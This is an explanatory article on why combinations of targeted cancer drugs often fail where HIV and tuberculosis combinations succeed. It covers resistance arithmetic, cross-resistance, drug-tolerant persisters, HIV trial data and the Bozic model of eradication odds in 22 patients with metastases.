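# Why combinations of targeted drugs often fail against cancer

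## How combining drugs is meant to prevent resistance

Combination therapy treats a disease with two or more drugs at the same time. It is meant partly to prevent resistance, the loss of a drug's effect on a disease that it used to control. A cell or virus that withstands one drug should still be vulnerable to another. Combinations control HIV for decades and cure most cases of tuberculosis. Against solid tumours (cancers that form a mass in an organ such as the breast, lung or bowel, unlike cancers of the blood), they often work only for a while before the cancer grows again.

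### Growth signals and targeted drugs

A healthy cell divides in response to growth signals. A hormone or similar molecule binds to a receptor protein, which switches on a second protein, which switches on a third, and so on until the cell copies its DNA and divides. Biologists call this chain a signalling pathway. In many cancers, a mutation (a change in the DNA) has left one of these proteins permanently switched on, so the cell and its descendants keep dividing without any signal. Some of the descendants travel to other organs and grow there as metastases. The tumour burden is the total number of cancer cells in a patient, including those in metastases.

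A targeted drug blocks a particular molecule that a cancer cell depends on, such as a mutated growth-signal protein. Chemotherapy, the older kind of drug treatment, is toxic to most cells, including healthy ones. According to the American Cancer Society, targeted drugs mostly do not affect normal cells, and they often stop cancer cells from copying themselves, whereas chemotherapy kills existing cells.

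The cells in a tumour differ from each other because DNA copying errors occur as they divide. A subclone is a group of cells that descend from one cell and share its mutations. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a review for cancer doctors, reports that up to 63% of the mutations in a tumour vary from one part of it to another. A biopsy therefore samples only some of the subclones.

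### How resistance arises

Resistance can arise whenever a drug kills some members of a large, varied population and spares the rest. *Two Worlds, One Battle* (Papaneophytou, 2026), which compares bacteria with tumours, therefore treats resistance as a general property of adapting cell populations. In a tumour of ten billion cells, a few thousand may by chance carry a resistance mutation, a heritable genetic change that lets a cell keep multiplying under a particular drug. The mutation might alter the drug's target so that the drug can no longer act on it, as the National Cancer Institute's *Targeted Therapy to Treat Cancer* describes, or it might activate a different growth pathway. Nobody would notice these cells before treatment. The drug then kills nearly all the others, and the tumour shrinks on the scan, sometimes until it is no longer visible. The resistant cells keep dividing and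 pass on the mutation, so the tumour that comes back consists largely of cells on which the drug has little or no effect.

Resistance mutations can arise without exposure to the drug. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria resistant to a virus arise by mutation before they are exposed to it, and *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of research on resistance to chemotherapy, traces the early work on cancer to that experiment. Four decades later Stephens et al., in *Identification of a subpopulation of MeCCNU resistant cells*, found cells resistant to a chemotherapy drug in mouse lung tumours that had never been exposed to it, an example of pre-existing resistance. New resistance mutations can also appear during treatment, for as long as cells keep dividing.

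Killing the sensitive cells may also help the resistant ones grow faster, though the basic account of resistance does not depend on this. Soyano and colleagues argue that the two kinds of cell compete for space and nutrients, so a drug that removes the sensitive cells leaves more for the resistant ones. They call this a hypothesis rather than an established principle in metastatic breast cancer, since much of the support comes from models, laboratory systems and other cancers.

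### How trials measure the delay

Because tumors usually shrink under treatment and then regrow, cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time from the start of treatment until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The National Cancer Institute's *progression-free survival* entry describes it more simply as the time a patient lives with the disease without it getting worse. Trials usually report the median, the time by which half the patients have died or had their cancer grow. Longer progression-free survival does not prove that patients live longer, because a cancer that starts growing later may still kill them just as soon.

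Trials compare two groups of patients, called arms, using a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one arm divided by the rate in the other. If the event is progression or death, a value below 1 favours the first arm. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that patients in the first arm who are still free of progression reach that event at half the rate of comparable patients in the second. The ratio alone doesn't show how many months patients gain. If the rates are constant, 0.5 could mean a median of six months instead of three, or two years instead of one.

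### The multiplication argument

Suppose that one cell in a million (10⁶) resists drug A and one in a million resists drug B. If the two resistances are independent, meaning that a cell which has one is no likelier than any other cell to have the other, the share of cells with both is the product:

1/10⁶ × 1/10⁶ = 1/10¹², or one in a trillion.

Soyano and colleagues use the same figures and add that such a cell may not exist even in a large metastatic tumour. The product is smaller if either resistance is rarer. *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse* gives the example of two antibiotics, where one bacterium in 10⁶ resists the first and one in 10⁸ resists the second. If the drugs act independently, one in 10¹⁴ resists both.

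*Cancer stem cells are underestimated by standard experimental methods* reported an average of 174,000 cells per cubic millimetre in twenty kidney cancers, and about two thirds of the cells in the tissue were cancer cells. At that density, a tumour of 100 cubic centimetres, almost six centimetres across, contains roughly 10¹⁰ cancer cells. About 10,000 of them would resist drug A and another 10,000 would resist drug B, so either drug alone would almost certainly fail. The expected number resistant to both is 0.01, so at most about one in a hundred patients with a tumour of this size would start treatment with a doubly resistant cell.

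A combination also reduces the supply of new mutants. According to *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance*, two drugs that suppress a population better than one leave fewer dividing cells that could mutate, regardless of how many mutations each cell would need to become resistant.

The one-in-a-million figure is the share of living cells that resist a drug. Multiplying the chances of a mutation at a single division instead would make double resistance seem too rare. If this chance is *u* for each drug, then *u*² is the chance that one division produces both resistances. But a cell can inherit resistance to A from a distant ancestor and acquire resistance to B much later. After *t* divisions, if resistant cells grow as fast as the others, a cell has a chance of about *ut* of resisting a given drug and about (*ut*)² of resisting both. Growth from one cell to 10¹⁰ takes at least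 33 doublings, so the doubly resistant share is about a thousand times larger than *u*².

Earlier researchers had multiplied the mutation rates for resistance to the two main tuberculosis drugs, and estimated that resistance to both would arise before treatment in about one case in ten million. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (2011), Colijn, Cohen and colleagues simulated the bacteria dividing, dying and mutating inside a patient, and found that a doubly resistant bacterium would arise in between one case in 3,000 and one in 20,000. Some of these bacteria die out again, which lowers the risk at diagnosis about tenfold. The estimate is higher partly because many bacteria die, so the population goes through far more divisions to reach a given size than it would without any deaths. The number of resistant bacteria also varied widely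 between simulated patients, because a mutation that occurs early leaves many descendants. Even when double resistance is rare on average, it can therefore be common from the start in a few patients. Both effects also apply to tumours, for which mathematicians have derived a fuller formula.

Even with the corrected numbers, two drugs give far better odds than one. Tuberculosis trials were the first to confirm this in patients. In British trials around 1950, resistance to streptomycin appeared in 70% of cases after 120 days on that drug alone, and in at most 9% when patients also took a second drug, PAS (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*). *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* lists the tuberculosis results among the evidence that supported combining drugs against childhood leukaemia.

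In breast cancer, combining drugs that require distinct resistance mechanisms has not guaranteed a cure. In their review, Soyano and colleagues give two examples of such combinations. One pairs trastuzumab with pertuzumab, which bind to different sites on the same growth receptor. The other pairs hormone-blocking treatment with a drug against CDK4 and CDK6, two proteins that drive cell division. They report median progression-free survival of around 18 months with the first pair plus chemotherapy and around 24 months with the second, and nearly all patients eventually progress. These gains are real but much smaller than one would expect if only one cell in a trillion could survive the combination.

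### Four assumptions

The multiplication argument holds if four things are true:

1. The population is small compared with the inverse of the joint probability. If one cell in 10¹² resists both drugs, the patient must have far fewer than 10¹² cancer cells.
2. No single change defeats both drugs.
3. Cells escape only through rare, heritable mutations.
4. Patients can take each drug at a fully effective dose.

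**Population size.** At the density of the kidney cancers above, 10¹² cancer cells would fill almost nine litres. Stephens et al. estimated a denser packing in their mouse tumours, about 10⁸ cancer cells in a fifth of a gram, at which 10¹² cells weigh two kilograms. Few patients have that much tumour, so the condition seems easy to meet at the assumed starting frequencies of resistance, but the result depends heavily on those frequencies. If one cell in 100,000 resists each drug, instead of one in a million, the joint frequency rises a hundredfold to one in 10¹⁰, and the six-centimetre tumour contains one doubly resistant cell on average. Population size here means the total number of cancer cells in the patient, so ten small metastases are as likely to contain a doubly resistant cell as one large mass with the same number of cells.

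**Independence.** A single change can make a cell resistant to two or more drugs, which is called cross-resistance. Soyano and colleagues give the example of a pump in the cell membrane that expels both drugs. If one cell in 10⁸ has such a pump, one cell in 10⁸ survives the combination, or about a hundred cells in the six-centimetre tumour, however rare the separate resistances are. There is a similar risk when two targeted drugs block the same signalling pathway at different points, because a mutation further down the pathway can restore the signal despite both drugs.

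A mutation can also make double resistance more common than the arithmetic predicts, without itself protecting the cell from either drug. Some mutations damage the machinery that keeps DNA intact, so the cell mutates faster in general. Suppose that one cell in a thousand is unstable in this way and is a hundred times likelier than the rest to resist each drug. The share of cells resistant to drug A rises by only a tenth, which a laboratory could easily miss, but the share resistant to both drugs becomes eleven times as large. This may partly explain why results with combinations are uneven. According to *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, the evidence that combinations stop resistance from emerging is conflicting, and in some settings they do no better than single drugs.

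Multiplying the odds of resistance to each drug assumes that resistance comes from rare, heritable mutations. But cells with identical DNA can behave very differently, as skin and nerve cells do, and a cell's ability to change its behaviour or type without a new mutation is called phenotypic plasticity. Under treatment, some cancer cells, called drug-tolerant persisters, enter a reversible, slowly dividing state in which the drug fails to kill them. Soyano and colleagues warn that non-genetic changes can arise faster than mutations and can protect against several drugs at once. Either property undermines the calculation. If one cell in 10,000 could enter a state that protected it from both drugs, a tumour of 10¹⁰ cells would contain a million survivors, and a third drug would remove none of them if the same state protected against it too.

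The argument for combining drugs assumes that a cell needs the right mutation to survive each drug. If the dose is too weak, cells without the mutation can survive too. In the 1960s Skipper, Schabel and Wilcox treated mice with leukaemia and found that one large dose cured more often than small daily doses, even though the daily doses added up to more drug. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* sets out their explanation, which is that a given dose kills a fixed fraction of the cells, however many there are. Three rounds that each kill 99.9% of the cells would therefore reduce a billion cells to one, while three rounds that each kill 90% would leave a million.

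But side effects add up as well. According to *From Unmet Medical Need to Drug Candidate*, cumulative toxicity often limits both the doses of combined drugs and the length of treatment. If a patient can tolerate drug B only at a dose that barely slows the cancer, a cell that resists drug A needs no second mutation to survive, and the combination gives little more protection than drug A alone. The tuberculosis trials tested this directly. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that 5 grams of PAS a day, taken with streptomycin, was all patients needed for clinical benefit. Yet after five months, 41% of patients on that dose had bacteria resistant to streptomycin, compared with 7% of those who took 20 grams.

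## HIV: three drugs that hold the virus for decades

The multiplication argument has its clearest success in HIV, even though the virus mutates far faster than human cells do and produces billions of new particles a day. In the early 1990s, a treated patient had a more than 80% chance of developing drug-resistant virus within a year. By the early 2010s, the chance was below 10%, according to *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV*. By then, doctors had moved from one or two drugs to three, and the drugs had improved.

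### How many resistant viruses a patient carries

HIV mainly infects CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. Inside the cell, a viral enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies the virus's genes from RNA into DNA, which becomes part of the cell's DNA. The cell then makes new virus particles, and a second viral enzyme, protease, cuts their proteins into the form the particles need to infect other cells.

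Reverse transcriptase makes many copying errors. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) gives a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ mutations per letter of the genome each time the virus infects a cell. About two thirds of these errors replace one letter with another. The genome has almost 10,000 letters, so roughly one newly infected cell in five carries such a change. Most measurements of the rate come from cell cultures, but Zanini, Puller and colleagues followed the virus in untreated patients for years. Their paper, *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* (2017), reports 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ mutations per letter per day, which agrees with the laboratory rate.

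Perelson and Ribeiro estimate that about 10⁸ cells are infected each day. A cell lives for only about a day once it starts producing virus, so roughly 10⁸ cells are producing virus at any moment. Infected cells release up to 10¹⁰ virus particles a day, according to *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance*, but most of these particles never infect a cell.

Suppose that resistance to each drug takes one particular letter change, which has a 10⁻⁵ chance of occurring in each newly infected cell. With 10⁸ newly infected cells a day, 10⁸ × 10⁻⁵ = 1,000 cells would acquire resistance to a given drug every day. Resistance to two drugs would arise in a single step about once in 100 days, and to three about once in 27,000 years.

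As with tuberculosis, the single-step figures underestimate how common multiple resistance is, since mutations can build up over generations. Without the drug, however, most resistance mutations slow the virus down, so mutants do not accumulate indefinitely. In the model that Zanini and colleagues use, the share of viruses with a mutation settles at *u*/*s*, where *u* is the mutation rate and *s* is the fraction by which the mutation slows multiplication. They estimate that about half of the mutations that alter a protein slow multiplication by more than 10%. With *u* = 10⁻⁵ and *s* = 0.1, one infected cell in 10,000 carries virus resistant to a given drug before treatment.

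That share may be somewhat low. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* reports resistance mutations in untreated patients at frequencies of 2 to 12 in 10,000, though several other important mutations were too rare to detect. The table therefore also gives the result for a share of one in 1,000. The table assumes that the mutations occur independently and that their harmful effects on the virus add up.

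| Resistant to | New cases per day in a single step | Infected cells before treatment, if 1 in 10,000 resists each drug | Infected cells before treatment, if 1 in 1,000 resists each drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two drugs | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Three drugs | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, a single drug is bound to fail, and patients given two drugs will often already carry a virus that resists both. With three drugs, between one patient in 10,000 and one in ten would start treatment with a virus that resists all three. When two different HIV variants infect the same cell, they can also recombine, producing descendants with mutations from both. But recombination also separates mutations, and the table already treats them as randomly mixed.

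### The trials of the 1990s

Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, blocks reverse transcriptase. Taken alone, it suppressed the virus for a year in only 5% of patients, according to figures from earlier trials collected in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps* (Feder, Rhee and colleagues, 2016). *Rationale for the design of an oncology trial* (Langhammer, 2013) cites a group of 111 people with haemophilia who took only zidovudine. Over 11 years, 85% of them developed symptoms or AIDS, or died.

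*Treatment with Indinavir, Zidovudine, and Lamivudine in Adults with Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (Gulick, Mellors and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial, begun in 1995, that compared one, two and three drugs. The 97 patients had already taken zidovudine for a median of about two and a half years. None had taken a protease blocker or lamivudine, which, like zidovudine, blocks reverse transcriptase. The researchers randomly assigned them to the protease blocker indinavir alone, to zidovudine with lamivudine, or to all three drugs. They counted the virus as suppressed when a millilitre of blood serum contained fewer than 500 copies of its RNA. The median at the start was about 43,000.

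The three-drug arm did so much better that the researchers changed the design and gave all patients all three drugs after at least 24 weeks on their original treatment. The trial then compared starting the drugs together with adding them in steps. *Simultaneous vs Sequential Initiation of Therapy with Indinavir, Zidovudine, and Lamivudine* (Gulick, 1998) reports the results after 100 weeks.

| Original treatment | Suppressed at 24 weeks | Suppressed at 100 weeks, after everyone had been offered all three drugs |
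|---|---|---|
| All three drugs | 28 of 31 (90%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Indinavir | 12 of 28 (43%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Zidovudine and lamivudine | 0 of 30 (0%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

By the second year all three groups were on the same drugs, but the patients who had started all the drugs at once were far more likely to have suppressed virus. Resistance probably accounts for much of the difference. After 24 weeks, 26 of 31 patients on zidovudine and lamivudine had virus that resisted lamivudine. When these patients added indinavir, lamivudine had already failed in most of them, and they had been taking zidovudine for years. Among patients on indinavir alone, 10 of the 19 with enough virus to analyse had indinavir resistance. In the three-drug group, 26 of 31 samples contained too little virus to analyse.

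Indinavir alone did better than zidovudine and lamivudine together, so the trial does not show that two drugs are always better than one. Indinavir was a stronger drug, and the patients' long use of zidovudine may also explain part of the result, because lamivudine would have been nearly the only drug in the pair that worked against virus already resistant to zidovudine.

Gulick and colleagues measured virus in the blood but not whether patients stayed healthy. *A controlled trial of two nucleoside analogues plus indinavir* (1997) did measure this, in 1,156 patients with more advanced infection. AIDS or death occurred in 6% of those on three drugs and 11% of those on two, a hazard ratio of 0.50.

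The benefit of the three drugs lasted for years in many patients, although the regimen was demanding. In *Six-year follow-up of HIV-1-infected adults*, Gulick, Meibohm and colleagues found that 16 of the 33 patients who started all three drugs together stopped the trial regimen before six years. Many of them did well on other drugs. Including patients on later regimens, 26 of the 33 had fewer than 500 copies at about six years.

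### Full doses, separate mutations and fewer new mutants

Patients in the trial took each drug at the same dose whether they received it alone or in combination, and only one of the 97 left because of a side effect. According to Langhammer, patients tolerate HIV combinations because the drugs are selective. They act on viral enzymes that healthy human cells do not need, whereas many cancer drugs block proteins that healthy cells also use. Selective drugs can still do harm. Indinavir caused kidney stones, which limited treatment in four of the patients followed for six years.

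The virus also needs a separate mutation to resist each drug. According to Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, doctors choose combinations in which a mutation that gives resistance to one drug does not give resistance to the others. They can do this because researchers have listed the important resistance mutations for each drug, and a laboratory can check a patient's virus for them before treatment. Even three drugs can fail if they are too similar. Feder and colleagues point to the combination of lamivudine, abacavir and tenofovir, which often fails quickly. All three block reverse transcriptase in a similar way, and the combination probably fails because some mutations weaken more than one of them.

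Suppression then cuts off most of the supply of new mutants. In the indinavir trial, most patients whose virus fell below 500 copies on three drugs also had fewer than 50, less than 1/800 of the median at the start. If the number of newly infected cells fell in proportion, it would drop from 10⁸ a day to about 10⁵, and the number of new single mutants would drop from 1,000 a day to about one. The true numbers may be even lower, since some of the remaining virus may come from cells infected long before treatment.

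Pennings argues that this smaller population may be the main benefit of combining drugs, and that the need for several mutations at once may matter less than biologists usually assume. Her evidence comes from patients whose treatment failed. In a British study of 4,306 people who started three-drug therapy between 1996 and 2003, 13% had resistant virus after two years. The virus resisted only one class of drug in 7% of people and three classes in just 1%. If a virus had to resist every drug before it could grow, treatment should rarely fail with resistance to only one.

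Pennings therefore modelled a virus that needs only a single mutation to grow during treatment. To fit the clinical data, such a virus would leave an average of about 1.017 successors per generation while the patient takes three drugs. It grows so slowly that its descendants usually die out by chance before they become numerous. Sensitive tests find rare resistance mutations in up to 40% of untreated patients, and this slow growth would explain why most of those patients still respond to treatment. Pennings estimates that mutants already present when treatment starts take over in about 6% of patients on three drugs.

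Her account is consistent with the multiplication argument. A virus that resists one drug can sometimes grow, but far less than it would without the other two. The British figures show that treatment fails more often than the bottom row of the table would suggest. This is because partial resistance can be enough for treatment to fail, particularly when the remaining drugs are weak or patients miss doses.

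### Better drugs, not just more of them

If better treatment makes suitable mutants scarce, it should also change how resistance spreads. With weak treatment, several viruses in the same patient can acquire resistance independently. Their descendants spread together, and the population stays diverse. With strong treatment, resistance starts with one rare mutant, whose descendants replace the other viruses and leave a population of near-identical ones. Biologists call the first pattern a soft selective sweep and the second a hard selective sweep.

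Feder and colleagues looked for this change in viral sequences from 6,717 patients, collected in studies between 1989 and 2013. Among patients taking only nucleoside drugs, the class that includes zidovudine and lamivudine, each resistance mutation was associated with a 4.3% fall in diversity. The fall was 13.6% when the treatment also included a non-nucleoside drug, which blocks reverse transcriptase in a different way, and 30.3% for the best combinations with a protease blocker. So resistance seems to have become rarer because suitable mutants became harder for the virus to produce.

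This evidence is indirect. The researchers usually had one sequence per patient and estimated diversity from positions where the sequencing did not give a single clear letter. They also could not tell why the better combinations produced fewer mutants. The virus might need more mutations to escape, the surviving population might be smaller, or patients might take drugs with fewer side effects more reliably. The researchers found no sharp improvement from two drugs to three. The share of patients with suppressed virus after a year ranged from 5% to 100% across treatments, and depended on which drugs were used as well as how many.

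Some patients now need only two drugs. *Two-Drug Regimens for HIV*, a review, reports that in several trials two-drug treatment was non-inferior to three-drug treatment, meaning any loss of effectiveness stayed within a limit set in advance. Guidelines now include such pairs as a first treatment in several situations. One pair combines lamivudine with dolutegravir, which blocks integrase, the enzyme that inserts viral DNA into the cell's DNA.

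In principle, two good drugs can be as hard for HIV to resist as three older ones. Suppose resistance to one drug takes two mutations instead of one, and each mutation is present in one infected cell in 10,000. Then only one infected cell in 10⁸ resists that drug. Adding a second drug that takes a single mutation to resist lowers the share resistant to both to one in 10¹², the same as for three single-mutation drugs. A combination's success depends on how many separate mutations the virus needs and how well the drugs suppress it in the meantime.

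### Latent infection and missed doses

Even the best combinations suppress HIV without curing it. Viral DNA remains in a small number of resting CD4 cells, which produce no virus until something activates them. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an estimate that this reservoir could last as long as 60 years, partly because the cells can divide without becoming active. If a patient stops treatment, the virus returns to its original level in about four weeks, according to Pennings. Hepatitis C leaves no comparable reservoir, and Papaneophytou reports that antiviral combinations clear it in more than 90% of patients.

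Missed doses allow resistance to develop. By week 32 of the indinavir trial, five patients in the three-drug arm had more than 500 copies of the virus, and in all five the virus was resistant to lamivudine. One had stopped treatment early, and three had taken the drugs irregularly. A common explanation is that some drugs leave the body more slowly than others, so a patient who stops all three briefly has only one left in the body. Pennings notes that interruptions also lead to resistance when the drugs leave the body quickly. She proposes that the virus multiplies during the gap and produces new mutants, which have an advantage when treatment restarts.

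## Twenty-two patients with metastases: a calculation of when two drugs fail

Human cells copy their DNA about 30,000 times more accurately than HIV copies its genes, but a patient with metastases may have a thousand times more cancer cells than an HIV patient has infected cells. Accurate copying makes resistance to two drugs rarer and a large population makes it more common, so it takes a calculation to tell how many drugs a tumour should need. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) did this for 22 patients in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* and concluded that two drugs should cure most of the patients, unless a single mutation can make a cell resist both.

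### A model of dividing and dying cells

The model is a branching process, in which each cell divides or dies at random, at fixed average rates and independently of the other cells. A lesion (a single tumour mass, such as one metastasis) starts as one cell that is sensitive to both drugs. At each division, a new cell may acquire a mutation that makes it resist drug 1, drug 2 or both. Treatment starts when the lesion reaches a given size. Cells that resist both drugs then continue to divide and die at the same rates as before, while all other cells die faster than they divide.

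The growth rates come from 68 lesions in 20 people with melanoma, a skin cancer, who took vemurafenib, which blocks a mutated growth-signal protein called BRAF. Doctors had measured 21 of the lesions twice before treatment, and these grew by an average of 1% a day. An earlier study had estimated that melanoma cells divide about once every seven days, or 0.14 times a day. For the lesions to grow by only 1% a day, 0.13 of the cells must die each day, or 13 deaths for every 14 divisions. Under vemurafenib the lesions shrank by a median of 3% a day, which corresponds to a death rate of 0.17. At that rate, a lesion of a billion cells takes almost two years to disappear.

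Bozic and colleagues assumed in their model that a given DNA letter has a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of mutating each time a cell divides, and that any one of about 50 different letter changes can make a cell resist a typical targeted drug.

In this model, a cell is either sensitive or resistant to a drug, with nothing in between. It is sensitive if a tolerable dose makes it die faster than it divides, and resistant otherwise. A cell that resists only drug 1 dies as fast under the combination as a cell that resists neither drug. The model therefore assumes that each drug works at full strength on its own, which is the fourth assumption of the multiplication argument.

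### The average number of doubly resistant cells

For a lesion about to start treatment, the average number of cells that resist both drugs is approximately:

*X* ≈ *M* × (*n*₁₂*μ* + *n*₁*n*₂*μ*²), where *μ* = (*u*/*s*) × ln(*Ms*)

- *X* is the average number of doubly resistant cells.
- *M* is the number of cells in the lesion.
- *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of mutations that give resistance to drug 1 alone and to drug 2 alone.
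- *n*₁₂ is the number of cross-resistance mutations.
- *u* is the chance that a particular letter changes at one division.
- *s* is the chance that the descendants of a single new cell never die out. It equals 1 − *d*/*b*, where *b* is the division rate and *d* the death rate. With the melanoma rates it is 1/14. (In the HIV section, *s* stood for the harm a mutation does to the virus.)
- *μ* is the average share of cells that carry a particular mutation when treatment starts, and ln is the natural logarithm.

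The full formula has one more term in *μ*², which is too small to matter here.

The share *μ* corresponds to *ut* in the multiplication argument, where *t* was the number of divisions. In a lesion of a billion cells, *μ* is about 250 times *u*, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A lesion would reach that size in only 30 doublings if no cells died, but cell deaths add many more divisions, as in the tuberculosis simulations.

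The two terms in the brackets correspond to two ways a cell can become doubly resistant. It can acquire one cross-resistance mutation, which happens in proportion to *μ*, or a separate mutation against each drug, which happens in proportion to *μ*². If 50 possible mutations confer resistance to each drug alone and none confers resistance to both, a lesion of a billion cells contains an average of 0.16 doubly resistant cells. If a change to just one of the 6.6 billion DNA letters in a human cell can confer resistance to both drugs, the average rises to about 250.

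### The chance of eradicating a billion cells

Resistant cells can die out by chance like any others, so their average number does not give the probability that treatment fails. Bozic and colleagues derived separate formulas for the probability of eradication. For a single cross-resistance mutation, simple counting gives the same result.

With 13 deaths for every 14 divisions, a lesion needs 14 billion divisions to reach a billion cells. Each division has a one in a billion chance of producing the cross-resistance mutation, so an average of 14 mutants arise. Only one in 14 leaves descendants that last, so each lesion has an average of one lasting resistant lineage. Because these lineages arise rarely and independently, the chance that a lesion has none is e⁻¹, or 37%.

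New mutants can also arise during treatment, since the cells keep dividing while the lesion shrinks. At 0.14 divisions and a net loss of 0.03 cells per cell per day, about 4.7 billion more divisions take place before the lesion is gone. They produce an average of 4.7 mutants, and a third of a lasting lineage. The chance that none lasts is e⁻¹ᐟ³, or 72%. Treatment succeeds only if no resistant lineage survives from either period:

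e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ᐟ³ ≈ 0.26

About one such lesion in four would disappear for good. The same formula gives 14% for a drug that shrinks the lesion by 1% a day and 32% for one that shrinks it by 7% a day. Even an infinitely strong drug could not raise the figure above 37%, because killing sensitive cells faster does nothing to the resistant cells already there.

If no single mutation confers resistance to both drugs, the chance of eradication is 99.9%. With only one drug it is practically zero, because any of 50 mutations would confer resistance and an average of 67 resistant lineages survive. A small lesion may still shrink below the detection limit of scans, which Bozic and colleagues put at about 63 million cells, and then reappear years later. Late relapse therefore does not require a special kind of dormant cell.

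### Why the average is misleading

If one possible mutation confers resistance to both drugs, a lesion of a billion cells contains an average of 250 doubly resistant cells, yet a quarter of these lesions are curable. The average is high because a few lesions contain enormous numbers of resistant cells.

In about one lesion in a million, the mutation occurs while the lesion is growing from 1,000 to 2,000 cells, and the mutant's descendants survive. Nearly all of the lesion's growth is still to come, so the mutant leaves about ten million descendants, which adds about ten cells to the average number of mutant cells per lesion. Every later doubling also adds about ten, because there are twice as many new mutants but each has time to leave only half as many descendants. Almost nine tenths of the average comes from mutations that occur before the lesion reaches 100 million cells, but only about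 one lesion in ten has a lasting mutation from that early.

Luria and Delbrück saw the same pattern in bacteria, and it explained why the simulated tuberculosis patients varied so much. It matters even more when a cell needs two separate mutations. The largest tumour burden among the 22 patients was 2.6 × 10¹¹ cells. If all these cells were in one lesion, the formula would give an average of about 70 doubly resistant cells, even without cross-resistance. The calculated risk that two drugs fail is 28%, much lower than that average alone would suggest.

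### The 22 patients

Curing a patient means eradicating every lesion, so Bozic and colleagues counted and measured all the metastases visible on scans in 22 people typical of those who join clinical trials. Eight had melanoma, seven had pancreatic cancer and seven had cancer of the colon or rectum. They had between one and 30 metastases each, and tumour burdens from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹¹ cells. The table shows seven of the patients. None received the treatments listed, so the percentages are calculated chances that treatment would fail.

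| Cancer | Metastases | Cancer cells | One drug | Two drugs, one cross-resistance mutation | Two drugs, no cross-resistance mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 18 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Melanoma | 30 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Colon | 14 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Pancreas | 8 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Colon | 3 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 100% | 88% | 0.2% |
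| Melanoma | 21 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 100% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Pancreas | 1 | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 100% | 68% | 0.1% |

The melanoma patient with 21 small metastases has about the same chances as the colon cancer patient with three larger ones, as expected from their similar cell counts.

Without cross-resistance, eight of the 22 patients have a better than 95% chance of a cure, and the expected number of cures in the whole group is about 20. With a single cross-resistance mutation, the expected number falls to 0.6, and all of that comes from the three patients with the smallest tumour burdens.

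A third independent drug would help the patients with the most cancer, but not if one mutation gives resistance to all three drugs. Bozic and colleagues found that lesions of the usual size in advanced cancer would then always come back. Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz had already reached a similar conclusion for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (2009). They modelled 10⁸ to 10¹³ cancer cells and concluded that, because of cross-resistance, adding a third drug to the two best then available would bring no further benefit.

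### Tumours and HIV compared

The same arithmetic can be used to compare tumours with HIV. For each HIV drug, *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* added up the chances of all the single mutations that give resistance. The total ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁵ per copy for tenofovir to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the protease blocker lopinavir. The corresponding figure for a tumour is 50 mutations at 10⁻⁹ each, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per division. The HIV cell counts below come from the previous section, and the tumour counts come from the formula for *X*, assuming no cross-resistance.

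| | HIV | Lesion of 10⁹ cells | Lesion of 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected cells or cancer cells | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Chance of new resistance to one drug, per copy or division | 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cells resistant to one drug before treatment | 10,000 to 100,000 | 13,000 | 1.6 million |
| Resistant to two drugs | 1 to 100 | 0.16 | 25 |
| Resistant to three drugs | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.0004 |

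Judging by the averages, a very large tumour and an HIV infection are about equally hard to treat with two drugs. The tumour may even be easier, because its average of 25 comes mostly from rare patients with early mutations. Bozic and colleagues calculated that two drugs would fail against only 12% of lesions this size. HIV replaces its infected cells every day or so and keeps producing new mutants, so its average is probably closer to what a typical patient carries.

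The number of cells alone doesn't explain why combinations fail against solid tumours, because two drugs that were independent and worked at full strength should cure most patients with metastatic cancer. With HIV, doctors can come close to independence by choosing drugs whose main resistance mutations they already know. With cancer, they would need to rule out that changing any one of the 6.6 billion letters in a cell's DNA could make it resistant to both drugs.

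Rapid cell turnover can change this result. If cancer cells divided every day instead of every week, with the same net growth, a lesion would need 100 divisions, rather than 14, for each cell it gained. Two drugs without cross-resistance would then fail in 37% of the 22 patients. Earlier models also showed that a combination has less of an advantage over a single drug in cancers with high turnover, according to *Mathematical models of targeted cancer therapy*, a review from 2006.

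Resistant cancer cells may also multiply more slowly than sensitive ones when there is no drug, as resistant HIV does. Bozic and colleagues simulated tumours in which each resistance mutation reduced a cell's net growth by up to 10%. With the full 10% reduction, the chance that two independent drugs would fail against 10¹¹ cells fell from 12% to 6%, or from 53% to 32% if the cells divided daily. Slower growth made little difference when a cross-resistance mutation was possible. For a lesion of a billion cells, the chance of failure fell only from 74% to 70%.

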